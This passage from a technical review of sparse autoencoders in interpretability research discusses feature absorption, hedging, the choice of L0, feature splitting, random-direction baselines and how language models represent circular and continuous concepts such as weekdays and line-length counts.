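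For each letter, *A is for Absorption* took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. In every SAE, these latents had lower F1 scores on average than the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, the pattern was reversed. Absorption would explain the missed words, but so would a firing threshold that is too high.

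Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent that misses "short", comes from a layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59. If this is absorption, latent 1085, which fires on "short" instead, should supply the missing "starts with S" information. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction.

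This shows only that the S component is present. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the gap by more than 6, according to Shi and colleagues, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When the researchers removed the part of latent 1085's decoder direction that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model's answer for "short" therefore depends on the latent's S component and not on the rest of what the latent encodes.

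Another experiment tested whether the general latents affect the model's answers across many words. The researchers set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a different letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs, this edit in layers 7 to 9 often made the model name the new letter, which suggests that the model reads first letters along directions that many words share. The edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption could explain the failures, because a latent specific to the word would still supply the original letter, but there may be other reasons.

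### Measuring how often it happens

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents for a letter. They train a classifier on one latent, then two, and so on, as long as each added latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splits such as the one between "l" and "L". Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents. For up to 200 of these words per letter, they estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer.

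A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1 greater than the next largest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

In Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, average absorption rates in the Gemma Scope SAEs reach about 0.35. The rates are higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and both trends fit the explanation. A latent for "short" can absorb the "starts with S" feature only if the dictionary is wide enough to contain that latent, and stronger sparsity pressure increases the benefit of activating one fewer latent. The rates vary widely between letters but show no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including those they trained on two other small models,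 Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Because widening the dictionary makes absorption more common, these results weaken the hope that a wide enough dictionary would settle on the model's own concepts.

The figures are rough. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a range of values works about equally well, but Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of how often the metric wrongly counts a word. The metric also misses cases of partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely off, and cases where the absorption is spread across several latents.

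The metric also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, the model has copied the letter from the word's token to the end of the prompt, where it will produce the answer, so changing latents at the word no longer affects the answer. A rate of zero from that layer onward would not mean that absorption had stopped.

Chanin and colleagues suggest a variant that works in every layer. It measures what share of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from latents other than the main ones, but unlike the original measure, it does not test whether the model uses that component. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar measure to families of concepts as well as first letters, which begins to address the reliance on a single task. But spelling remains the usual test, even for dictionaries designed for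 hierarchies, such as *Tree SAE* (2026).

There is little independent evidence on how reliable the scores are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and found that most of them distinguish poorly between similar SAEs. The audit left out the absorption score, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring general quality.

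A deeper limitation is that the metric uses a supervised probe as the standard of correctness. The researcher chooses the category "starts with S", and the probe shows that a linear classifier can recover it from the activations, but not that it is one of the model's own units. The absorption rate therefore measures how far an SAE departs from a human category that the model can apply but that may not be one of its own units.

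### Hedging, the error of narrow dictionaries

Absorption increases with dictionary width, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrower dictionaries have a different problem. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature, a latent for one feature takes in part of a correlated feature. They call this hedging, and it results from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

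Take the same parent and child as before, but with only one latent. If its direction is the parent's, it reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child entirely, for an expected squared error of 0.05. Now tilt the direction towards the child by an angle $\theta$. With the best possible activation on each input, the expected error is

$$0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the error on inputs with the parent alone, and the second is the error on inputs with both. The total error is smallest, at about 0.038, when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, or $\theta$ is about 13 degrees. The best single latent is therefore a mixture with roughly a quarter as much child as parent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a one-latent SAE on features with these same frequencies and found about the same mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never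 occurs alone, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often.

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. Almost every feature in a language model is presumably correlated with some others, and even very wide dictionaries miss features, so we should expect some hedging everywhere.

To measure hedging, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside a copy with no added latents. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose some of its component along a feature once that feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but was still present at 65,536.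 In one case, a new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in such links.

Narrow dictionaries therefore mix features together in a single latent (hedging), while wide ones have general latents that fail to fire on some inputs they should cover (absorption). Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off, because their nested design reduces absorption but their small inner dictionaries increase hedging.

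The word "absorption" can itself cause confusion here. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for something closer to the opposite, in which a single latent for fruit replaces separate ones for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose that $k$ such children are active, each with the shared fruit direction plus a part of its own of length $\alpha$, and that every active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. One shared latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

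$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

When two children are active and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. Sparsity pressure can therefore remove specific latents as well as leave gaps in general ones, depending on how different the children are and how many occur together.

### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers have usually treated L0, the number of latents active per input, as a free choice in which a higher value improves reconstruction but makes the description less simple. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value. They generated data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with different values of L0. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures of features. With 5, every latent mixed correlated features.

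These mixtures lower the loss. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE whose dictionary was the true features. When an SAE can use only five latents but eleven features are active, it reconstructs the input better if each latent includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In another experiment, they began training with too low an L0 and then raised it to the correct value, but many latents remained wrong. Starting with too high an L0 did not cause such lasting errors.

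Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. The researchers estimate it indirectly from the average similarity between decoder directions, because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The average is better for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding the best one, since some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best value, because at an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to fire too often and others not often enough.

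The SAE with the gap at "short" has an L0 of 59, which may well be too low. Absorption becomes rarer as L0 rises, so a higher L0 might reduce the number of such gaps. It probably wouldn't eliminate them, because in the two-feature example any positive penalty favours full absorption.

These results also complicate comparisons between dictionaries of different widths. Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 dictionaries all use about forty latents per token. If that is too few, some of the differences between widths may reflect changes in how the latents mix features rather than a finer division of the model's concepts.

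A mixed latent can easily be called an error only with artificial data, where the experimenter knows the true features. Shi and colleagues point out that a language model may itself merge strongly correlated features. An SAE with a merged latent would then describe the model correctly, even though its latents didn't match a list of the concepts in the text. We would need evidence about the model as well as the SAE to tell whether the "rel" latent was hedging or whether Gemma really does represent the attribute and stylesheets partly as one thing.

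### Where the gap lies

Latent 6510 fires on many words that begin with S but not on "short". The interventions show that this gap is in the latent, not in the concept the model uses to name first letters. On "short", the model's answer depends on a component along a direction that the probe learned from many words beginning with S. For this task, the model's category therefore includes "short", as one would expect.

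The interventions make it less likely that the model lacks a general feature for S and that the probe merely combines many features for single words. If the model went directly from each word to its letter, we would have no particular reason to expect the part of "short" that matters to be the part it shares with other S words. Later layers could still add up word-specific features into something that resembles the probe, but a sum that the model uses to name the first letter of many different words is effectively a general feature. The evidence fits the nested hypothesis, on which the model represents both "short" and "starts with S", better than a flat list of words. It does not settle where the boundaries between features lie, for example whether capital and lowercase S are one feature or two.

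This explanation rests on a detailed study of one word and one pair of latents. The absorption metric applies the first intervention to many words and SAEs, but it omits the second, which showed that the S component in particular was responsible. A cosine similarity of 0.025 with the probe is also much weaker evidence than the 0.12 for "short". Many gaps in first-letter latents probably arise in the same way, but this is less certain for any particular word.

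Spelling is also an unusually favourable case, because "short" begins with S in every context, so the parent feature always applies. In other hierarchies, the parent may apply only in some contexts. If a fruit latent doesn't fire on "tomato" in a recipe, a tomato latent may have absorbed the fruit feature. Or the model may not be treating tomatoes as fruit in that context, in which case the fruit latent is right not to fire. Distinguishing these explanations would require a prompt whose answer depends on whether the tomato is a fruit, with the same two interventions applied to the tomato latent.

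## Would features split even if the model's concepts had fixed boundaries?

The gap at "short" turned out to lie in a latent, not in the concept that the model uses. Splitting could also come from the SAE, but it is tempting to read it as a fact about the model, by an argument like this:

1. As dictionaries get wider, latents keep splitting into more specific ones.
2. If the model had a fixed stock of concepts, splitting would stop once the dictionary had a latent for each of them.
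3. Therefore the model has no fixed stock of concepts.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and there is good evidence that features keep splitting, at least up to the widths researchers have tried. The weak premise is that splitting would stop if the underlying concepts were fixed. We can test this without a language model by choosing the concepts ourselves and working out what an SAE does with them.

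### Six features, nine latents

Return to the three colours and three shapes of Leask and colleagues, an example that they credit to Smith (2024). Suppose that each colour and each shape has its own direction, that all six directions have length one, and that they are mutually perpendicular. A blue square then has the activation $h = c + s$, where $c$ is the direction for blue and $s$ the direction for square. A dictionary of six latents and a dictionary of nine both reconstruct it perfectly:

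$$h = 1 \cdot c + 1 \cdot s, \qquad h = \sqrt 2 \cdot \frac{c + s}{\sqrt 2}.$$

With six latents, two fire at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. With nine, a single blue-square latent fires at strength $\sqrt 2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The decoder's constant term can lower these penalties to about 1.63 and 1.15 by accounting for the average activation, but their ratio stays the same.

The loss is not lowest at six latents. If all nine combinations are equally common, adding one blue-square latent to the original six lowers the average penalty by about 0.065, and reconstruction stays perfect. The saving grows with the number of attributes. With four attributes of ten values each, there are 40 features but 10,000 combinations, and a dictionary with a latent for every combination halves the penalty from 4 to 2. Splitting could therefore continue until there are 250 times as many latents as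 true features. Absorption needed one feature to imply another, but here the attributes can be completely independent.

Splitting stops at nine latents in this example only because every blue square has the same activation, so a tenth latent would not lower the loss. If some squares are pale blue and others deep blue, the proportions of $c$ and $s$ vary. A single direction then no longer fits all blue squares, and separate latents for pale and deep ones lower the loss further.

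### Two clusters and a thousand latents

Latents can also multiply when each input has only one feature, so there are no features to combine. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, generated points from two clusters in a 100-dimensional space. The cluster centres are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each at distance 2 from the origin, and every point is a centre plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The clusters are more than 95% separable, so the data contain one binary concept with a fairly sharp boundary. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre, and an SAE with only two latents learns it over a range of penalties.

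The researchers then built a dictionary of 1,000 latents without training it. They used 1,000 random points from the same two clusters as the latents' directions and gave every latent the same firing threshold. Across the penalties they tried, this random dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-latent dictionary. Overfitting cannot explain the result, because the random directions do not depend on any training set. The researchers also trained SAEs with many latents on the same data, and these SAEs also used many latents rather than two.

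This happens because the noise contributes 100 to the average squared length of a point, while the cluster centre contributes only 4. Two latents can reconstruct only the part along $\mu$, so even a crude set of 1,000 directions captures more. By a rough calculation from the settings, each random latent fires on at most about 3% of the points in its own cluster and much more rarely in the other. Someone who saw only the latents might conclude that there were hundreds of narrow concepts.

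The noise is real variation, so the extra latents do describe something in the data, but they do not correspond to any concept. A language model's activations also vary in many ways unrelated to a given concept.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. They studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The correct name can come first or second, and Wang and colleagues (2023) had shown that the model uses this order to avoid copying the repeated name. The order also has a simple representation. Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations for each order to get one direction per order, then replaced one direction with the other. More than 80% of the time, the model gave the same answer as it does with activations from a prompt in the other order.

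But SAEs trained on one of the attention heads involved typically spread this binary property over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of prompts with the same order, the groups hardly overlapped, and the researchers found no clear meaning for any of them. Latents from SAEs trained with different random seeds and training sets resembled one another more than chance would predict, so chance differences in training don't fully explain the split.

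This is a counterexample to the claim that splitting would stop. The model uses a property with exactly two values, and the SAE divides it into ten or more pieces. The example covers only one property in one attention head, and the training set contained only 20,000 prompts of a single kind. Makelov and colleagues add that the SAE may not have failed, since the binary property may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations. But in that case, the best sparse description is a poor guide to the variables the model uses, and the argument from splitting still fails.

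### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both survive

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general account of when latents can coexist. It uses the same loss as an ordinary SAE but drops the encoder, so the latents' strengths can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss. When the loss is at a minimum, no small change to the dictionary can lower it. This gives a condition that every set of latents must satisfy, and for two latents we can derive it by hand.

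Let latents 1 and 2 have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length one, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Now reduce latent 1 by a small fraction $\epsilon$ of latent 2's strength, and tilt latent 2's direction to make up for it:

$$z_1 \to z_1 - \epsilon z_2, \qquad d_2 \to d_2 + \epsilon d_1 .$$

The reconstruction stays the same. If $m$ is the average strength of latent 2, the change saves $\epsilon m$ on latent 1. But $d_2$ is now longer by about $\epsilon \cos\theta$, and restoring it to length one makes latent 2 fire more strongly, which adds back $\epsilon m \cos\theta$. The net saving is $\epsilon m (1 - \cos\theta)$.

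The difficulty is with inputs on which latent 2 fires and latent 1 is off, because $z_1$ would become negative there. To prevent this, we can raise $z_1$ on every input by $\epsilon M$, where $M$ is the greatest strength that latent 2 reaches while latent 1 is off. The decoder's constant term cancels the effect on the reconstruction, but the penalty rises by $\epsilon M$. The original pair is stable only if this cost is at least as large as the saving:

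$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{M}{m}.$$

Unrelated sparse features easily satisfy this inequality. If latent 2 fires at strength 1 on 5% of inputs, sometimes while latent 1 is off, then $M/m$ is 20, while the left side is at most 2.

Now suppose latent 1 fires exactly where the label "dog" applies, and latent 2 exactly where "labrador" applies. Every labrador is a dog, so latent 2 never fires while latent 1 is off, and $M = 0$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the two latents have the same direction. A dictionary that gives them separate directions is therefore unstable. The absorption example was a special case with perpendicular directions.

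The dictionary can avoid nested categories in two ways. It can replace the dog latent with one latent for each breed, which is splitting, or it can keep the labrador latent and restrict the dog latent to all other dogs, which is absorption. Both turn nested categories into mutually exclusive ones, which are much easier to keep stable. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the finer categories is "none of the others".

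Even if a model represents both "dog" and "labrador", as the nested hypothesis proposes, the best dictionary will not contain a faithful latent for each. So when a general latent disappears from a wide dictionary, the model may still have the general concept. Dorrell likewise concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

To test the condition, Dorrell used an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations it was not trained on, 22 pairs violated the condition at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. Violations also appeared in code and in French and German text. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for foreign words in English text fires so widely that it is active wherever a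 latent for "as" and "like" is. In English text like the SAE's training data, the two hardly ever fire together.

These results fit the theory, but the test is lenient. A pair can pass if the child fires strongly without the parent on a single token, and each sample had about 65,000 tokens. The test also covers only common latents. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% of tokens still produced no violations, but a latent for labradors would presumably be much rarer than that. The results therefore provide little evidence about the specific concepts for which absorption is most troublesome.

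Dorrell also notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a minimum, and that the tests covered pairs of latents but only some larger sets. A pair can therefore pass the tests and still show some absorption, as in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data where the child feature sometimes occurred without its parent. Another limit Dorrell notes is that the theory leaves out the encoder, which restricts what real SAEs can learn.

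Even a concept with a fixed boundary can require several latents, because each ReLU latent in the encoder has a flat boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that one latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate the whole concept from everything else. No flat boundary can do this for a concept surrounded by others, however sharp its edge. Several latents firing together can enclose it, but if its edge is rounded, adding more latents keeps improving the fit. For a smooth convex region in $r$ dimensions, the proven bound on the error with $m$ latents shrinks in proportion to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. In 21 dimensions, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many latents. This result concerns latents that fire together, whereas split latents usually fire on different inputs, but it shows that a fixed boundary need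 not correspond to a fixed number of latents.

### Where splitting would stop

As in the blue-square example, whenever two latents with different directions fire on an input, a single latent that points straight at the activation can reconstruct it equally well with less total strength. If the dictionary can be as wide as we like, we can repeat this until each data point has its own latent. This result, which Dorrell credits to Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), holds regardless of which concepts produced the data.

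A smaller dictionary can do equally well if data points share directions. Let $b$ be the decoder's constant term. Points on the same ray from $b$ differ only in their distance from it, so one latent can represent all of them. Points within a distance $\lambda$ of $b$ need no latent. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray with a point farther than $\lambda$ from $b$. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents fired, one for each arm.

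Splitting would stop at the true number of concepts only if each input contained one concept, each concept had a single direction, and there was little noise. But tokens in a language model carry many features at once in varying proportions, so nearly every token probably lies on its own ray. Continued splitting is therefore about as likely whether or not the model's concepts have fixed boundaries, and it should hardly change our view of whether they do.

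Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than data points, and training may not find the best dictionary at any width. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the true features when the number of latents equals the number of features. They generated data from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per input, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

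When all features were equally common, a design that keeps the 20 largest activations on each input recovered 99.9% of them, but three other designs recovered almost none. In one of these, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, the best design recovered 43% and the others recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the most common features. All four still explained about 71% of the variance.

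Packing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions is a severe test, but the features were fixed, independent and equal in number to the latents, and most of the SAEs still failed to recover them. If a dictionary of the correct width does not contain the true features, there is no reason to expect splitting to stop at that width.

### Readable latents and random directions

A defender of the argument could reply that many split latents are too meaningful to be artefacts. The GPT-2 latents for name order had no clear interpretation, but the base64 latents for letters, digits and encoded text had clear ones. If a wider dictionary divides a concept into pieces that people can recognise, those pieces may be real units.

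How much weight this carries depends on how easily a latent can look meaningful. Makelov and colleagues cite a warning from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) that interpreting a direction from the examples that activate it most can make it seem meaningful when it isn't. To see how much of an SAE's apparent success depends on what it learned, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they had restricted. All had 73,728 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

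One version fixed the decoder directions at random values drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. Another fixed the encoder directions at random values, so training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. A third kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The scores below are for a design with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs.

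| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classifying texts with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Classifying texts with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

To measure readability, the researchers had one language model describe a latent from the examples that activated it most strongly, and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.88. With a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, and the readable ones included a latent for words that express kindness.

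The random encoder is the most relevant control for readability, because each latent's firing pattern comes from a random direction. Almost a third of these latents can still have a usable label, which suggests that similar texts already have similar activations, so even a random direction often groups texts that have something in common. Some of this structure may come from the text itself. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who used SAEs to find features even in language models with random, untrained weights. Shi and colleagues also point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

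The near-random decoder is a weaker control than it may seem because its latents can still learn a great deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoders could also learn, so the latents' good scores do not show that learning is unnecessary.

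Trained dictionaries do better against the stricter controls. The editing test measures whether changing a few latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. The score averages success at the intended change and success at preserving everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The score of 0.55 for random decoder directions is therefore close to useless, while 0.72 is a real but modest success. Across two models, several layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at classification with one latent in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20.

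Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs with random decoder directions were much worse at controlling GPT-2's choice of name than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts. But SAEs trained on general web text did no better than the random ones.

Trained latents therefore capture something that random directions mostly miss, but readability alone is weak evidence that a latent is a unit of the model. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not of SAEs as such. Neither they nor Makelov and colleagues ran the test of splitting that the question of granularity requires. That test would divide one latent's inputs along random directions and compare the pieces with those that a wider dictionary finds. If the random pieces were just as readable and just as useful for editing, there would be no more reason to think the learned split is real than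 to think a random one is.

### What a split can show

If the activations of all base64 tokens lay on one ray, a single latent could represent them all, and dividing them among several latents would not lower the loss. A stable split into letters and digits therefore suggests that the two kinds of token have activations in different directions, so the model holds information that distinguishes them. Bricken and colleagues found different next-token predictions for the two kinds, which suggests that the model also uses this information. But letters and digits could still be either two concepts or two values of a property within a single base64 concept.

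A split that recurs across random seeds is better evidence of structure in the data than one that appears only once, but it still may not correspond to a concept. For example, the GPT-2 latents for name order recurred across seeds but had no clear meaning.

The absence of a split is harder to interpret. In the same GPT-2 attention head, the activations represent both the name the model should give and the name it should avoid. Removing either kind of information has about the same effect on the answer. Makelov and colleagues trained many SAEs on these activations, with up to 8,192 latents, using prompts that contained 216 names. The SAEs often had a latent for each of the correct names, but none had latents for more than 22 of the names to avoid.

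The directions for the correct names were only slightly longer on average. When the researchers subtracted part of these directions from the activations, latents for the other names began to appear. A slightly stronger signal in the same activations can therefore keep an SAE from separating items that the model distinguishes and uses.

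## What happens when a concept is continuous?

Name order, base64 and first letters all consist of separate items, and SAEs can split such items whether or not the model does. The case for missing boundaries is stronger for concepts without separate items, such as temperature, which runs from freezing to scorching with no natural place for one concept to end and another to begin. To make that case, we first need evidence that language models represent some concepts along smooth manifolds.

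### A circle of weekdays

The best-known example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents by the similarity of their decoder directions and examined the part of the activation that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 Small, the days appeared in order around a circle in one group's reconstruction. Two other groups showed the same pattern, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century.

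Two dimensions can represent a single circular feature or two unrelated features with a direction each. To distinguish such cases, Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of its coordinates separates it into features that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way, and breeds of dog, with one direction per breed, in the second. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible, because knowing one coordinate always limits the possible values of the other, and both are almost always non-zero.

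The researchers then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Meta's open model Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. At the token for the day, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

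So the model reads from the circle which day or month the question named. But it may not find the answer by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

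### Is the space between the days used?

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that the days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon, and seven points can lie on a circle without the model using the space between them. They looked for intermediate values with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral 7B, another open model, these phrases moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time.

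Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The time of day moved the activation around the weekday circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day outside the circle rather than in the gaps between weekdays.

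Gupta and colleagues also moved the layer 2 activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In a large sample of web text, the activations fell into seven clusters with little between them.

An earlier result favoured continuity. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving activations along a fitted curve keeps the model's behaviour close to natural, while moving them in a straight line does not. Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response when they intervened at layer 28, near the output. They expect activations there to represent mainly the model's predictions, and the probabilities of "Monday" and "Tuesday" can change gradually even if the model has no concept of a day between them.

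The directions for separate concepts can form a circle just because of how often the concepts occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small autoencoder on passages from Wikipedia. Its input recorded only whether each of 10,000 common words was present in a passage, and it compressed this record into 1,000 numbers. Each month was either present or absent, yet the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. When the directions of related months overlap, the autoencoder can use one month to help reconstruct another. In wider versions of the autoencoder, the months' directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

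Prieto and colleagues call such on-off features presence-coding, and contrast them with value-coding features, from which a linear probe can read a quantity. They trained another network to judge the relative positions of American cities, using data in which every pair of cities occurred together equally often. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, because the task required them. They therefore suggest checking whether a geometric arrangement merely reflects co-occurrence. Their autoencoder does not predict text, so it shows only how a language model's circles could arise. Either way, a circle of weekdays is compatible with seven concepts that have fixed boundaries.

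### Counting characters on a curve

A better candidate for a continuous concept is the number of characters already in a line, which a model has to track to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

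The average layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A curve is a sensible compromise. Along a single direction, the counts would be either very close together or spread over an enormous range of vector lengths, while 150 perpendicular directions would use far too many dimensions.

The model regularly uses the middle of this curve, unlike the gaps between weekdays, because ordinary lines pass through every character count. To test whether the model relies on the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They also found attention heads that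 rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near. This works at any width because the counts are in order along the curve.

The number of characters is an integer, so it is not strictly continuous. But probes trained to read the count are typically off by about five characters, which suggests that the representations of neighbouring counts overlap.

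Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million cover the curve. The dictionary was trained as a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that spans several layers at once. One latent fires from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and later ones fire over longer ranges. Two or three are active at a time, and combining their directions reconstructs the curve well. The range of 35 to 55 characters correctly describes when the one latent fires, but it doesn't correspond to a boundary in the curve.

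Such latents can be hard to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks and could tell them apart only after plotting their activity against the character count. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* documents ways that automatic descriptions of similar latents in open models fail.

### Covering a circle with latents

A circle shows why an SAE would divide a manifold at all. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and the dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced directions in the same plane. A point between two neighbouring directions is a sum of those two. If the angle between the directions is $\gamma = 2\pi/n$ and the point lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the first, the two strengths are

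$$\frac{\sin(\gamma-\varphi)}{\sin\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\gamma}.$$

Reconstruction is perfect for any $n$ of three or more. The sparsity penalty, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is the sum of the two strengths, and its average around the circle is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

| Latents | Arc on which each fires | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.273 |
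| 8 | 90° | 1.055 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.006 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0° | 1 |

Adding latents always lowers the penalty, but each addition lowers it by less than the last. The boundaries between arcs depend on the latents' directions. Rotating all the directions together by any angle leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing about the circle determines where the boundaries fall.

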